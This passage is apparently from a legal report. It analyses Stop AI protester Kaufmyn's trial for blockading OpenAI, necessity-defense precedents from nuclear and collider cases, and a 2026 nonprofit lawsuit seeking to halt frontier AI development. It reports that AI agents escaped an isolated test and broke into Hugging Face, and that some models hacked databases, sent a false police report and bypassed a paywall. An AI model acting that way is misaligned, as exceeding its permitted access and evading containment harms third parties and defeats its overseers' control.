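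Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. On November 21, Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge. Levy (2025), in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, reported that the hearing ended with a new trial date of December 5. The court later moved the trial to January 29, and it began in June.

Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ last* (2026) reports that a judge quashed the subpoena in December, but gives no reasons. One possible reason is that Altman's views on extinction would be irrelevant unless the defense could argue necessity, and nobody had yet decided whether it could. Kaufmyn seemed to accept this link, saying it would be "more than appropriate" to call Altman "if we get the necessity defense," and that her legal team hoped to reissue the subpoena. Reports of the trial mention no testimony from Altman.

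### Did the jury consider necessity?

The question was still open when Kaufmyn came to court on June 1, 2026. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity. Kaufmyn guessed the trial would take ten days if the judge allowed the defense and less if he did not. The District Attorney announced the verdict on June 9, the seventh working day. The shorter trial is only slight evidence that the judge refused the defense, because her estimate was rough and may have included time for Altman to testify.

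Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* (2026) offers a better clue, reporting that Stuart Russell appeared as an expert witness for Kaufmyn. Russell is the Berkeley computer scientist who had testified for Elon Musk in May. A judge who had ruled out necessity altogether would normally have excluded Russell as irrelevant, much as the federal judge kept extinction scenarios out of Russell's testimony for Musk. So Judge Michael Begert, who appears to have presided, probably let the defense present at least some evidence of necessity. The reports don't make clear what Russell told the jury.

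Russell might have testified for another reason. *People v. Hsiung*, decided a month before Kaufmyn's trial, allows a defense of good-faith mistake about the law. Duane Morris explains that this defense applies to crimes that require a specific intent, such as trespass with intent to interfere with a business, one of Kaufmyn's charges.

Russell would have been an odd witness on that point, though. An AI researcher can explain why a person might fear AI, but not why she would think the law allowed her to block a door. Hsiung, by contrast, had obtained opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor that his plan was lawful. Kirchner's phrase "civil disobedience" also suggests that at least one of the protesters knew they were breaking the law.

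Two press accounts suggest that the judge let the jury consider Kaufmyn's necessity defense. ynet reported that jurors were not convinced that her fear justified breaking the law, which implies that they considered the question. But the article appeared two months after the verdict and relied at least partly on other news reports, and a journalist could easily have written the same sentence if the judge had never allowed the jurors to consider necessity. 48 Hills, a San Francisco news site, wrote in an opinion piece that Kaufmyn "used a defense of necessity." Its writer had spoken to her, but the description would also fit the Delta 5, who presented their whole necessity case before the judge refused to instruct the jury on it.

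Kaufmyn said after the trial that the verdict surprised her "given the testimony we had" from Russell. Her surprise makes most sense if the jurors were allowed to acquit her based on his testimony, though she may also have hoped they would acquit her regardless of their instructions.

Complete exclusion of the evidence looks like the least likely ruling. The published accounts do not establish whether Begert then instructed the jury on necessity. His jury instructions would answer that question and should be in the court's file (case number 25404422).

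We also cannot tell which element failed. If Begert refused the instruction, he must have found too little evidence for at least one of California's six elements. If he gave it, the jurors rejected the defense without explaining why, and their reasons may have differed.

The emergency requirement was probably the hardest to meet. In November 2025, Kaufmyn said she and her co-defendants believed there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years." Even a risk that near does not distinguish the day of the blockade from hundreds of others. Reichstadter came closer to the last-chance reading of imminence when he wrote that nobody knew which day would be the last on which people could stop the race to superintelligence. But a prosecutor could reply that if nobody knows which day is the last, the defense cannot show that it was the day of the protest.

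### Fourteen days or seven?

The jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts. Mishaan said Begert dismissed the business-interference charge "because of first amendment issues." She probably meant the charge under section 602.1, which exempts people engaged in constitutionally protected activity. If so, the right to free expression helped Kaufmyn more than the necessity defense did, as it had for some of the French activists who took portraits of President Macron. The other three convictions apparently stood.

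On June 22, the court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail. Mishaan explained that she would serve only seven because each day in custody counts as two. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) therefore calls it a seven-day sentence, while ynet reports 14 days and says she would serve about half. Kaufmyn began her term on August 14.

The court also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. She had faced up to a year in jail and had expected about 30 days.

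She is the first person known to have served a sentence for an anti-AI protest. IBTimes UK reported that she was believed to be the first person jailed for one, but Reichstadter had already been in jail in December 2025 while awaiting trial.

District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the jury had rejected the idea that "protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end." Her statement did not mention necessity or the dangers of AI. 48 Hills responded that the blockade had never threatened public safety. Jenkins did not identify anyone it had put at risk. A chained door could trap people in a fire, but the offices were closed that day. Prosecutors can prove trespass without showing that it endangered anyone, so this dispute has little bearing on whether the jury was right to convict.

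Kaufmyn said she was not the one who should be in jail. In her view, AI executives know the dangers and carry on anyway, which she called "unconscionable and reprehensible." After the sentencing, she told reporters that the verdict had made her "disappointed in humans" and that Stop AI was turning its attention to San Francisco's legislators because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies."

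A prosecutor could use that last remark against her if she stood trial for another blockade. The Delta 5 had lost their defense because of similar testimony about political solutions.

### The other defendants and the chance of an appeal

Kaufmyn was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco, although police had arrested several since 2024. Neither of her two co-defendants had received a verdict by then. Kirchner left the group in November 2025. He missed a hearing on November 21, and Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest. On the first day of Kaufmyn's trial, Gazetteer SF reported that nobody in Stop AI had seen him since he disappeared.

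Police arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI's headquarters on December 4, 2025, for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away, and he was held in jail without bond. He was free by June 1, when he spoke at a press conference before Kaufmyn's trial. The press has not reported an outcome in his case.

Mishaan said she would challenge the order keeping Kaufmyn away from OpenAI, but news reports mention no appeal against the convictions. An appeal could have produced a ruling on whether AI protesters may use the defense, especially if Begert had refused to instruct the jury on it. If he gave the instruction and the jurors didn't believe Kaufmyn's case, she had much less to appeal.

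### How much can one verdict establish?

Because Begert's ruling is uncertain, Kaufmyn's case could belong in any of three groups used earlier for the climate trials. The dismissed charge belongs in the fourth.

| Outcome | Climate example | What it would mean in Kaufmyn's case |
|---|---|---|
| Barred before trial | Foster, pipeline valve | Jurors never decided whether the danger excused her |
| Evidence heard, instruction refused | Delta 5, rail blockade | The judge found too little evidence for at least one element |
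| Decided on the merits | Portland rail blockade, though that jury could not agree | Jurors did not find all six elements proved |
| Ended on other grounds | London train protest | True only of the charge that Begert dismissed |

Her punishment was much lighter than the prison sentence Michael Foster received for shutting an oil pipeline, but heavier than that of the New York pipeline protesters whom a judge convicted and discharged without penalty.

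Neither a jury's verdict nor a trial judge's ruling on a defense binds any other court. The next San Francisco judge who tries an AI protester could let the jury consider necessity, regardless of what Begert did. *Hsiung* involved chickens and ducks, but that judge would probably learn more from it because it is an appellate decision with written reasons.

The verdict also does not settle whether AI is dangerous. A juror who accepted everything Russell said could still have convicted Kaufmyn because she could have protested on the sidewalk. Even if the jury considered necessity, she had the burden of proving it, so jurors could have rejected the defense without finding that AI is safe.

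The conviction offers modest evidence about how jurors behave. Some climate juries deadlocked or acquitted even after a judge had barred them from considering the defense. Kaufmyn's jury heard from one of the world's best-known AI scientists and still convicted her on every count. The verdict came about a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and protesters arrested since that break-in can cite it as a reason for their fears.

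## How did courts treat earlier claims that a technology could end the world?

Climate protesters could point to a harm that had already begun. People who feared nuclear war, or a physics experiment that might destroy the planet, asked judges to act on something that had never happened, as opponents of frontier AI do now. The United States destroyed two Japanese cities with nuclear bombs in 1945, but no two nuclear-armed countries have used such weapons against each other. The nuclear protesters were mostly defendants pleading necessity, while opponents of the experiment sued to stop it.

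### Nuclear protesters in the federal courts

On December 21, 1983, guards at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California caught Walter Dorrell near a plant that assembled MX nuclear missiles. He had a sledgehammer, bolt cutters and a can of spray paint, and slogans were already on the building. In a video made two days earlier, he had said he wanted to pound a missile into scrap metal that could become an instrument of peace. To support his defense, he offered to present the video, his own testimony and three other witnesses on the threat of nuclear war. The trial judge excluded the defense, and the jury convicted him.

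In *United States v. Dorrell* (1985), the Ninth Circuit upheld the rejection of Dorrell's necessity defense on two grounds. He had a lawful alternative in the political process, and he did not explain how breaking into the base would end the missile program. The court did not decide whether nuclear war was imminent. Dorrell had offered evidence that years of political effort had achieved nothing, but the court thought he "differs little from many whose passionate beliefs are rejected" by the majority. It feared creating a defense for everyone who loses a political argument.

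Judge Ferguson agreed with the result but distinguished necessity from civil disobedience. Someone who commits civil disobedience accepts that the law applies to her and breaks it anyway, often hoping to change it. A defendant who pleads necessity claims that society, faced with the same choice, would have done what she did. On that view, the Stop AI co-founder who called the OpenAI blockade an "act of civil disobedience" was not describing necessity.

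On June 13, 2000, Raul Maxwell walked onto a navy base on the Puerto Rican island of Vieques in protest, fearing that Trident submarines, which carry nuclear missiles, were taking part in exercises there. In *United States of America v. Raul Maxwell* (2001), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Puerto Rico, assumed for the sake of argument that trespassing was the lesser evil, but it rejected his necessity defense on the three other elements. The judges found no imminent harm, since his best evidence of a submarine nearby was a picture on a Navy website from 1996. They called his hope of driving the submarines away "pure conjecture," and they treated his letter-writing, demonstrations and attendance at a treaty conference as proof that he had legal options.

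The judges also doubted that a nearby nuclear submarine would be an imminent harm without "some kind of realistic threat of detonation." This is discouraging for an AI protester, because the missiles already existed, while the system she fears may not. She could answer that the Navy controlled its submarines, whereas she fears a system nobody controls.

The defense also failed when defendants alleged present harm. In the First Circuit's *United States v. Sued-Jimenez* (2001), other trespassers on the same base argued that the Navy's bombing was already killing civilians and making residents ill. They lost on the causal link and lawful alternatives, partly because earlier protests had never achieved "more than a temporary cessation" of the exercises. The Navy left the Vieques range in 2003, after years of such protests. The judges may have underestimated what the protests could achieve together,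 though no single trespasser could have shown that her own protest would make the difference.

### The English fence cutters

In England's *R v Hill and Hall*, decided in October 1988 and reported the next year, the two women who planned to cut the fence of an American naval base in Wales relied on the statutory defense of protecting property. According to the Court of Appeal's *R v Kelleher* (2003), the judges accepted everything Hill said about her reasoning, then asked whether, on the facts as she believed them, cutting a strand of wire could amount to protecting her home. They thought the act "far too remote from the eventual aim," reasoning close to the American requirement of a causal link. They also found no evidence that she believed the danger was immediate.

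Sir John Smith, a leading criminal law scholar, had already criticized this approach in an earlier fence-cutting case. The statute covers damage done "in order to" protect property, which seems to refer to the defendant's purpose. Smith accused the judges of reading that phrase as "by an act likely to." In *Kelleher*, the court conceded that the words concern a defendant's state of mind but followed the earlier decisions anyway. Paul Kelleher had knocked the head off a statue of Margaret Thatcher because he thought Western policies were leading the world to destruction. The jury at his first trial was allowed to consider this excuse and could not agree on a verdict. The judge at his second trial did not let the jury consider it and told them to convict.

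### Two California precedents

AI protesters in San Francisco should worry most about *In re Weller*. Its facts are unusually close to those of the OpenAI blockade because the defendants trespassed at a private company. They ignored a warning and entered the property of Lockheed, which made the Trident missile, to hand leaflets to arriving employees. One proposed witness, Robert Aldridge, had led a Trident design group at Lockheed and would have testified that the missile was suited to a first strike and made nuclear war imminent. An AI protester would want a similar witness, a researcher who had left a frontier company and could explain the danger from firsthand knowledge.

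Aldridge's testimony would have made no difference in *In re Weller* (1985), where the California Court of Appeal found the offer of proof insufficient because the defendants had lawful alternatives. The defendants had borrowed an argument from a prison escape case, in which a history of futile complaints could help excuse an escape. The court replied that a prison is not a democracy, and that people in a free country never run out of chances to vote or protest lawfully against a policy they think unwise. This is the strictest form of the open-channel standard. In 2021, Washington's Supreme Court accepted almost the same argument the Weller defendants had made, when it let George Taylor rely on his history of futile attempts to influence officials.

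Justice Scott went further in a separate opinion, writing that there is "no defense by whatever name" for people who break the law to protest government policy. A second justice joined him, so two of the three justices endorsed a ban much like the one *Schoon* adopted six years later.

California trial judges must follow published Court of Appeal decisions unless those decisions conflict. A San Francisco judge can disregard *Schoon*, a federal ruling, but would need a reason not to follow *Weller*. The most promising is that *Weller* concerned national defense, which elected officials control, whereas OpenAI decides for itself what to build. But the *Weller* court's reasoning about lawful alternatives depends on little more than whether legislators can regulate the activity, and they can regulate OpenAI. The First Appellate District, which covers San Francisco, also decided *Hsiung*, the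 2026 animal-rescue case, according to Duane Morris.

The other precedent, the San Diego Superior Court's *People v. Weber* (1984), probably guides judges outside San Diego without binding them. It combined cases against people who had demonstrated at General Dynamics, a military contractor, and at a submarine base. One trial judge refused the necessity defense, and another instructed the jury on it, but that jury also convicted. The reviewing judges suggested that the defense might matter less than the protesters thought, and held that no jury should have received the instruction. They wrote that necessity is "not a cause or a potentiality." They reasoned that if fear of nuclear war could excuse trespass, hunger could excuse looting a market.

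One ruling in *Weber* does help protesters. At sentencing, a trial judge complained that three defendants had stolen the court's time and used it to influence public opinion. The reviewing judges ordered new sentences, partly because a court may not punish someone more harshly for choosing a trial. The Stop AI defendants, who said they were going to court to raise awareness, could have cited that rule.

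Lower courts were reluctant to test these limits. In 1985 a California municipal judge named Strople refused the defense to people who had protested at a military electronics conference. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that he invited their lawyer to appeal, saying that a judge at his level should not be "breaking new ground." Levitan (1987), in *Putting the Government on Trial*, urged appellate courts to recognize the defense in some nuclear protests, but the table shows that the defense had little success.

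| Case | Where the defense failed | What the court left open |
|---|---|---|
| *Weber*, 1984 | Imminence, lawful alternatives | Causal link |
| *Weller*, 1985 | Lawful alternatives | Everything else, including whether California recognized the defense |
| *Dorrell*, 1985 | Causal link, lawful alternatives | Imminence |
| *Hill and Hall*, 1989 | Link between cutting the fence and protecting property; immediacy | Whether the women's fears were correct |
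| *Maxwell*, 2001 | Imminence, causal link, lawful alternatives | Whether trespass was the lesser evil |

Only the *Weber* court came close to treating nuclear war as a speculative harm. The other courts did not need to, because the defendants would have lost even if war was likely.

### A lawsuit against the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider is a 27-kilometer ring under the French-Swiss border where physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, smash beams of particles together. On March 21, 2008, a few months before it started up, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Honolulu to block it until there was a safety report and an environmental assessment. Wagner had studied physics and done cosmic ray research at Berkeley, according to the Honolulu Advertiser.

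They described three ways the experiment might destroy the Earth. It might create a strangelet, a hypothetical kind of matter that would convert the planet into more of itself. It might create a magnetic monopole, a particle with a single magnetic pole, and start another runaway reaction. Or it might make a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. They acknowledged that competing theories predicted other outcomes.

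*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) recounts how physicists had been answering fears about black holes from colliders for nine years, and how their reasons had changed. In 1999 they gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that, under certain assumptions, the new collider could. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such black hole would rapidly evaporate through Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed. The next year a pioneer of the theory behind Hawking radiation questioned it.

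CERN then commissioned new work, and in 2008 the physicists Michelangelo Mangano and Steven Giddings published an argument that did not depend on Hawking radiation. In some scenarios, they concluded, a black hole would grow too slowly to be dangerous. For the others, they relied on astronomical evidence. Cosmic rays strike stars with more energy than the collider can produce, so if such collisions made dangerous black holes, some very dense stars called white dwarfs would have trapped them and been destroyed long ago. Astronomers still observe those stars. CERN's safety group concluded that there was "no basis for any concerns" about new particles or forms of matter. Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist, disagreed, and Mangano and Giddings answered some of his objections but not all.

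The government gave the safety report to Judge Helen Gillmor, but she never had to assess it. The plaintiffs' only route into federal court was an environmental law that requires agencies to study the effects of "major Federal actions." *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), decided in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, held that American involvement in the collider was not a major federal action. The United States had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, about 9%, and had a nonvoting seat on CERN's council. Gillmor dismissed the case on September 26, 2008. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists," but that Congress had not passed the environmental law to provide a forum for it, and she referred people who wanted that debate to the political process.

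The collider was already out of action that day. A faulty electrical connection had damaged 53 of its magnet units a week earlier.

According to Tan, an editor at a technology law journal, the government had also argued that the plaintiffs had no injury of their own, because the collider could affect them only by destroying the whole world. Gillmor did not reach that argument. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) did decide the case on standing, but for different reasons. The court reasoned that Wagner had alleged at most "potential adverse consequences," and that a speculative fear was not an injury. Even if it were, the court added, a missing environmental report would not cause the destruction of the Earth, and an American order could not bind CERN, which the plaintiffs had never properly served.

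The appeals court called the fear speculative without discussing the physics. It could have drawn on a brief opposing the appeal from a group of physicists, including two Nobel laureates, who complained that the plaintiffs had misrepresented the physicists' earlier filing as support, according to the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009). The decision is unpublished and sets no precedent. When the court issued it in August 2010, the collider had been running high-energy experiments for months.

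### A German complaint and two plutonium launches

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court engaged more with the science in February 2010. A German citizen argued that her government had to act against the collider experiments because the constitution obliges it to protect life. The judges refused to take up her complaint because she had not coherently explained how the collider could destroy the Earth. They held that a general distrust of established physics was not enough and that, however large the feared harm, she had to address the evidence against her claim at an adequate scientific level.

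The German judges required a plausible mechanism before they would weigh the loss at all, a requirement missing from Learned Hand's formula. Someone who fears AI could probably meet this test more easily than the collider's critics, since she can cite an international scientific report and AI agents that have already evaded their controls.

Opponents of plutonium-powered spacecraft had a plausible account of how an accident could cause harm. In 1964 an American satellite failed to reach orbit and scattered about a kilogram of plutonium through the atmosphere. In 1989 activists asked a federal judge in Washington to stop the launch of Galileo, a probe bound for Jupiter, and in 1997 others sued in Hawaii over Cassini, which was carrying about 33 kilograms of plutonium dioxide to Saturn. Critics said an accident could cause millions of cancers, a disaster well short of the end of the world.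 Both judges refused to stop the launches, and both missions left Earth safely.

These plaintiffs, too, relied on environmental law, under which a judge can ask whether an agency has studied a danger properly but can't forbid a project because she considers it too dangerous. NASA estimated that Cassini had less than a one-in-a-million chance of accidentally re-entering the atmosphere when it later flew past the Earth. A judge had reason to be careful with such figures. A space shuttle launched Galileo in 1989, and NASA managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 before *Challenger* broke up in 1986 on the program's twenty-fifth flight.

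### Examining the people instead of the physics

No judge had ruled on whether the collider was dangerous, so in *The Black Hole Case*, law professor Johnson (2009) proposed a way for judges to decide such cases without settling the science. He expected courts to face other doomsday cases, including some about "artificially intelligent machines."

Judges normally rely on experts, but Johnson saw several reasons why that fails in a case about CERN's collider. CERN said that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research. All five members of the group that wrote its 2008 safety report worked in its theory division, and Giddings had already arranged a visiting position at CERN while he was writing his paper. Assessing the danger also required answers to some questions that the collider might itself help to answer, such as whether Hawking radiation exists.

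His other objection concerns very small probabilities. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its reasoning contains a serious mistake. If the reasoning is wrong, suppose the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then:

0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

That is one in a million, a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The inputs are invented, but the point holds whenever a calculated risk is much smaller than the chance that the calculation is wrong.

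Johnson therefore proposed that judges examine how likely the experts are to be mistaken. He divided the inquiry into defects in the underlying theory, faulty scientific work, credulity and neglect, and bias and influence. Judges are used to such questions. A judge who doesn't understand white dwarfs can still ask who paid for a report, whether its authors have been wrong before, and whether anybody tried hard to prove them wrong.

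Johnson concluded that the safety of CERN's collider was a more complicated question than it looked, though he did not conclude that the collider was dangerous. In 2007 a design flaw made one of its magnets explode in a test. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built the magnet, said he was "dumbfounded" that four engineering reviews had missed a simple balance of forces. In 2010 John Ellis, a CERN theorist who had worked on a safety report, called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion." This seemed to Johnson to confirm that the safety research had aimed at a particular result.

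### Would the method work?

Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. Ellis made his remark while explaining that every new worry "always comes back to the cosmic-ray argument," and he added that the public was entitled to have CERN demonstrate its case. A mathematician might equally call the failure of the next proposed perpetual motion machine a foregone conclusion. Physicists should also change their arguments when they learn something new, so CERN's decision to drop Hawking radiation as its main defense could count in its favor.

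A more basic objection is that a compromised expert can still be right. White dwarfs exist regardless of who employs the physicist citing them as evidence. If a judge looks only at incentives and past errors, she may discount an argument that outsiders can check. The German court demanded that critics engage with the science to prevent that mistake, but this demand is hard to meet when nearly everyone with the necessary training works with the laboratory being criticized.

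Opponents of almost any large project, including a vaccine or a new crop, could also use Johnson's four inquiries to produce a long list of conflicts of interest and old mistakes. Drug companies, for example, test their own drugs, and aircraft makers employ most of the people who understand their aircraft. Such a list might justify an independent review, but the judge would still not know the probability of disaster or how much doubt is enough to stop the work.

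Johnson's method is therefore most useful for deciding how much weight an assurance deserves. Even if the assurance proves worthless, someone still has to show that a danger exists.

### Developers who say their work is dangerous

In the collider cases, outsiders warned that the machine might kill everyone, and the people building it said there was nothing to worry about. With frontier AI, some of the most prominent warnings come from the people building it, so their companies can hardly give a judge a report that finds no basis for any concern.

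This makes much of what Johnson's method was designed to do unnecessary. A plaintiff who wants to show that the danger is credible can quote the companies' experts instead of discrediting them. But the four inquiries apply to warnings as well as assurances, and the companies will still offer narrower assurances that a particular model is safe enough to train or release. The table shows what a judge might examine in each case.

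| Johnson's inquiry | The collider | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in the theory | Nobody had observed Hawking radiation | Nobody can reliably predict how a more capable model will behave |
| Faulty work | Four reviews missed a flaw in a magnet | Agents escaped from a test that OpenAI had meant to isolate |
| Credulity and neglect | A CERN theorist called safety reviews a foregone conclusion | OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in |
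| Bias and influence | CERN employed every member of its safety group | Companies test models they intend to sell, and OpenAI could redact METR's report |

The AI companies also have no equivalent of the cosmic-ray argument, which is that planets and stars have survived billions of years of natural collisions more violent than CERN's. There is no such record for machines more capable than people, so a judge who distrusts the developers has less independent evidence to rely on.

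The developers' admissions support a protester's claim of danger, as Aldridge's testimony would have in *Weller*, but that is not the element she most needs help with at trial. The collider would have suited a necessity defense better in some ways, because it was a single machine with a known starting date and no rival was close to finishing another. A protester who disabled it could have expected to postpone the danger for about as long as the repairs took, but she would have lost because there was so little reason to believe in the danger.

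The admissions are more useful to people who sue. Wagner and Sancho could not show a credible threat or get an order against the laboratory that ran the machine. The nonprofits that sued in November 2026 can quote the defendants on the threat, and those defendants are the companies themselves, most of which have their headquarters within about an hour of the courthouse.

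## Can a civil court order AI companies to stop?

The nonprofits that sued on November 12, 2026 want a San Francisco judge to bar five frontier AI companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one each had at the time of filing, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The order would also bar the companies from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable AI.

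To get a court order stopping AI companies, plaintiffs must show that they can sue over a harm that hasn't happened, that the companies are breaking an existing law, and that the danger justifies stopping the work. Lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were cautious about such a case.

### The nonprofits' evidence

The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for them. It names seven legal entities as defendants, including two each for OpenAI and SpaceX.

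The complaint begins with the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and then lists smaller incidents. According to the news stories it cites, OpenAI's models tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico and got into an Australian government health database, while Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall around Georgia's vote-count data. A judge would want evidence about each company before restricting it, since Meta isn't responsible for what OpenAI's agents do.

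The rest of the argument relies heavily on executives' warnings, at least one of which is weaker than it looks. The complaint quotes Sam Altman as saying in 2015 that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world." In a fuller version of the quote, in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he says it will "sort of" do so. The author, who was himself suing the company, thought Altman was probably joking.

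Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, points out that the complaint tends to treat developers' incomplete understanding of their systems as proof that they can't control them. But regulators let companies sell drugs whose risks can be measured and limited, even though nobody can predict exactly how a new drug will behave in every patient. The July break-in is better evidence that developers lack control than any admission of ignorance, because OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents involved and failed.

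### Suing over a risk in federal court

The federal law of standing is one likely reason the nonprofits chose a state court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that expanded government surveillance of foreigners abroad. They feared that the government would intercept their calls to clients and sources, and some had paid to travel to meet people in person instead. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they lacked standing. The majority wrote that a future injury must be "certainly impending" and that plaintiffs cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that does not meet that test.

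The test is somewhat less strict than "certainly impending" suggests. In a *Clapper* footnote, the Court acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, and in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014) the justices unanimously treated such a risk as an alternative to certainly impending harm. But they have never said how likely harm must be for the risk to count as substantial.

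The most encouraging precedent for someone who fears an unlikely disaster is *NRDC v. EPA*, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided in 2006. The EPA had let farmers and others keep using methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. By one estimate, this gave each person about a 1 in 200,000 chance of developing nonfatal skin cancer over a lifetime. The Natural Resources Defense Council had nearly half a million members, so about two to four of them would get cancer because of the rule. The court held that this gave the group standing to sue, though the group then lost on the merits. The court had earlier measured the risk per year and found it trivial, but it withdrew that opinion.

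A group that fears AI could present much larger numbers. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 1%. An organization with 500,000 members would then expect 5,000 deaths on average, about two thousand times as many as the NRDC's cancers. But the two risks have different structures. Skin cancers strike people separately, so the chance that at least one of the NRDC's members would get one was:

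1 − (1 − 1/200,000)^500,000 ≈ 92%

Extinction would kill every member of a group that sues, so if the risk of extinction is 1%, the chance that it kills at least one member is also 1%, however many people join. A judge who reads *NRDC v. EPA* as a case about near-certain harm to somebody would therefore find that it doesn't help the group.

Federal courts have also retreated from that decision. Public Citizen, one of the nonprofits now suing the AI companies, lost a 2008 case about tire-pressure monitors because the same appeals court had begun to require a "substantial probability" of harm as well as an increased risk. The next year, in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, the Supreme Court held that an organization can't rely on the statistical likelihood that some unnamed member will be harmed. It made an exception for cases where the challenged activity affects every member, and extinction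 fits that exception well. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the risk was substantial.

### Lost money in California

California's constitution has no equivalent of the clause from which federal judges derive these limits, and the state's courts let people bring some public-interest lawsuits without having been injured themselves. The Unfair Competition Law (UCL) allowed this until 2004, when voters changed it after some lawyers had used it to extract settlements from small businesses. A private plaintiff must now have suffered an "injury in fact" and lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The California Supreme Court reads "injury in fact" much as federal courts do, so a risk of death that everyone shares isn't enough for an organization to sue under the UCL.

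An organization may be able to sue because it has spent money. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), an association of doctors objected to an insurer's policy on out-of-network referrals. The association's staff spent 200 to 250 hours advising doctors and trying to change the policy. The California Supreme Court held that staff time diverted this way can count as lost money or property. The organization must have been responding to a threat to a mission it already had, and its spending must be separate from the cost of the lawsuit.

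The nonprofits appear to have drafted their complaint with that decision in mind. They allege that advancing AI has forced them to redirect resources from planned activities to emerging threats, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026). EconoTimes attributes this claim to Irreplaceable in particular. Irreplaceable may be the best placed to make it, because the companies could reply that a group like the Alliance for Secure AI exists to work on AI, so it has diverted nothing. The companies could also argue that the groups chose to campaign about a danger that may never materialize, whereas Aetna's policy was already affecting the association's member doctors.

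Federal courts do not accept this basis for standing. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that medical groups opposed to an abortion drug could not gain standing by spending money to gather information and campaign against it. If the AI companies moved the nonprofits' case to federal court, they could probably show that the nonprofits lack standing there, but they would gain little, because the federal judge would normally send the case back to state court.

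Plaintiffs might have standing because of the staff time they have spent, even though the possible death of everyone on Earth might not be enough. This is a little strange, but it helps plaintiffs in practice. They have already spent the money, so they can establish standing without first proving that catastrophe is likely.

### Which law are the companies breaking?

The UCL's ban on "unlawful" practices borrows from other laws, so a plaintiff has to identify a law that the business has broken. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

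- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors
- trying to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- putting advanced models into use although they could cause a catastrophe
- putting models into use that break into other people's computers
- putting models into use that their developers may be unable to contain

The hacking claim has the clearest legal basis. Section 502 of the California Penal Code makes it a crime to knowingly access someone's computer system and data without permission. The companies would answer that they never knew their agents were doing so. That defense gets weaker with each incident, because a company that keeps running the same kind of agent after several break-ins at least knows that more are possible. The legislature probably never considered whether that knowledge amounts to "knowingly" accessing a particular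 computer.

No California statute forbids developing superintelligence, and SB 53 requires only disclosure. For most of the list, the plaintiffs therefore have to rely on nuisance or on the UCL's separate ban on "unfair" practices. Some California courts decide whether a practice is unfair to consumers by weighing its harm against its usefulness. Others require a closer connection to a policy the legislature has already adopted. The plaintiffs would do better under the weighing test, since they could argue that the harm includes extinction.

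### Nuisances that haven't happened yet

California defines a nuisance as anything that injures health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Australasian Lawyer reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property, including computer systems.

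Courts have used nuisance law to shut down an industry before. In the 1870s, California gold miners used jets of water to wash whole hillsides into the rivers. The debris buried farms and raised the riverbeds until towns flooded. In *Woodruff v. North Bloomfield Gravel Mining Company* (1884), a federal judge in San Francisco forbade the mining companies to dump any more, which largely ended hydraulic mining in the region. But he could see the damage, and more debris would clearly make it worse.

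*Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981) is closer to what the nonprofits need. A company had state permits to bury toxic chemicals at a site in Illinois, partly inside the village and above an abandoned coal mine. At a 104-day trial, experts testified that the mine could subside and let the chemicals escape, and that some of the chemicals could react and explode. The judge ordered the company to close the site and dig up the waste. The Illinois Supreme Court affirmed, finding it "highly probable" that the site would cause a substantial injury and holding that judges don't have to wait for such an injury before acting.

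Justice Ryan agreed but thought the majority's test was too rigid. In his view, the required probability should fall as the possible harm becomes more severe. This would help people who fear extinction, but he didn't say how far the probability could fall. No other justice's vote depended on his opinion, and Illinois decisions don't bind California judges.

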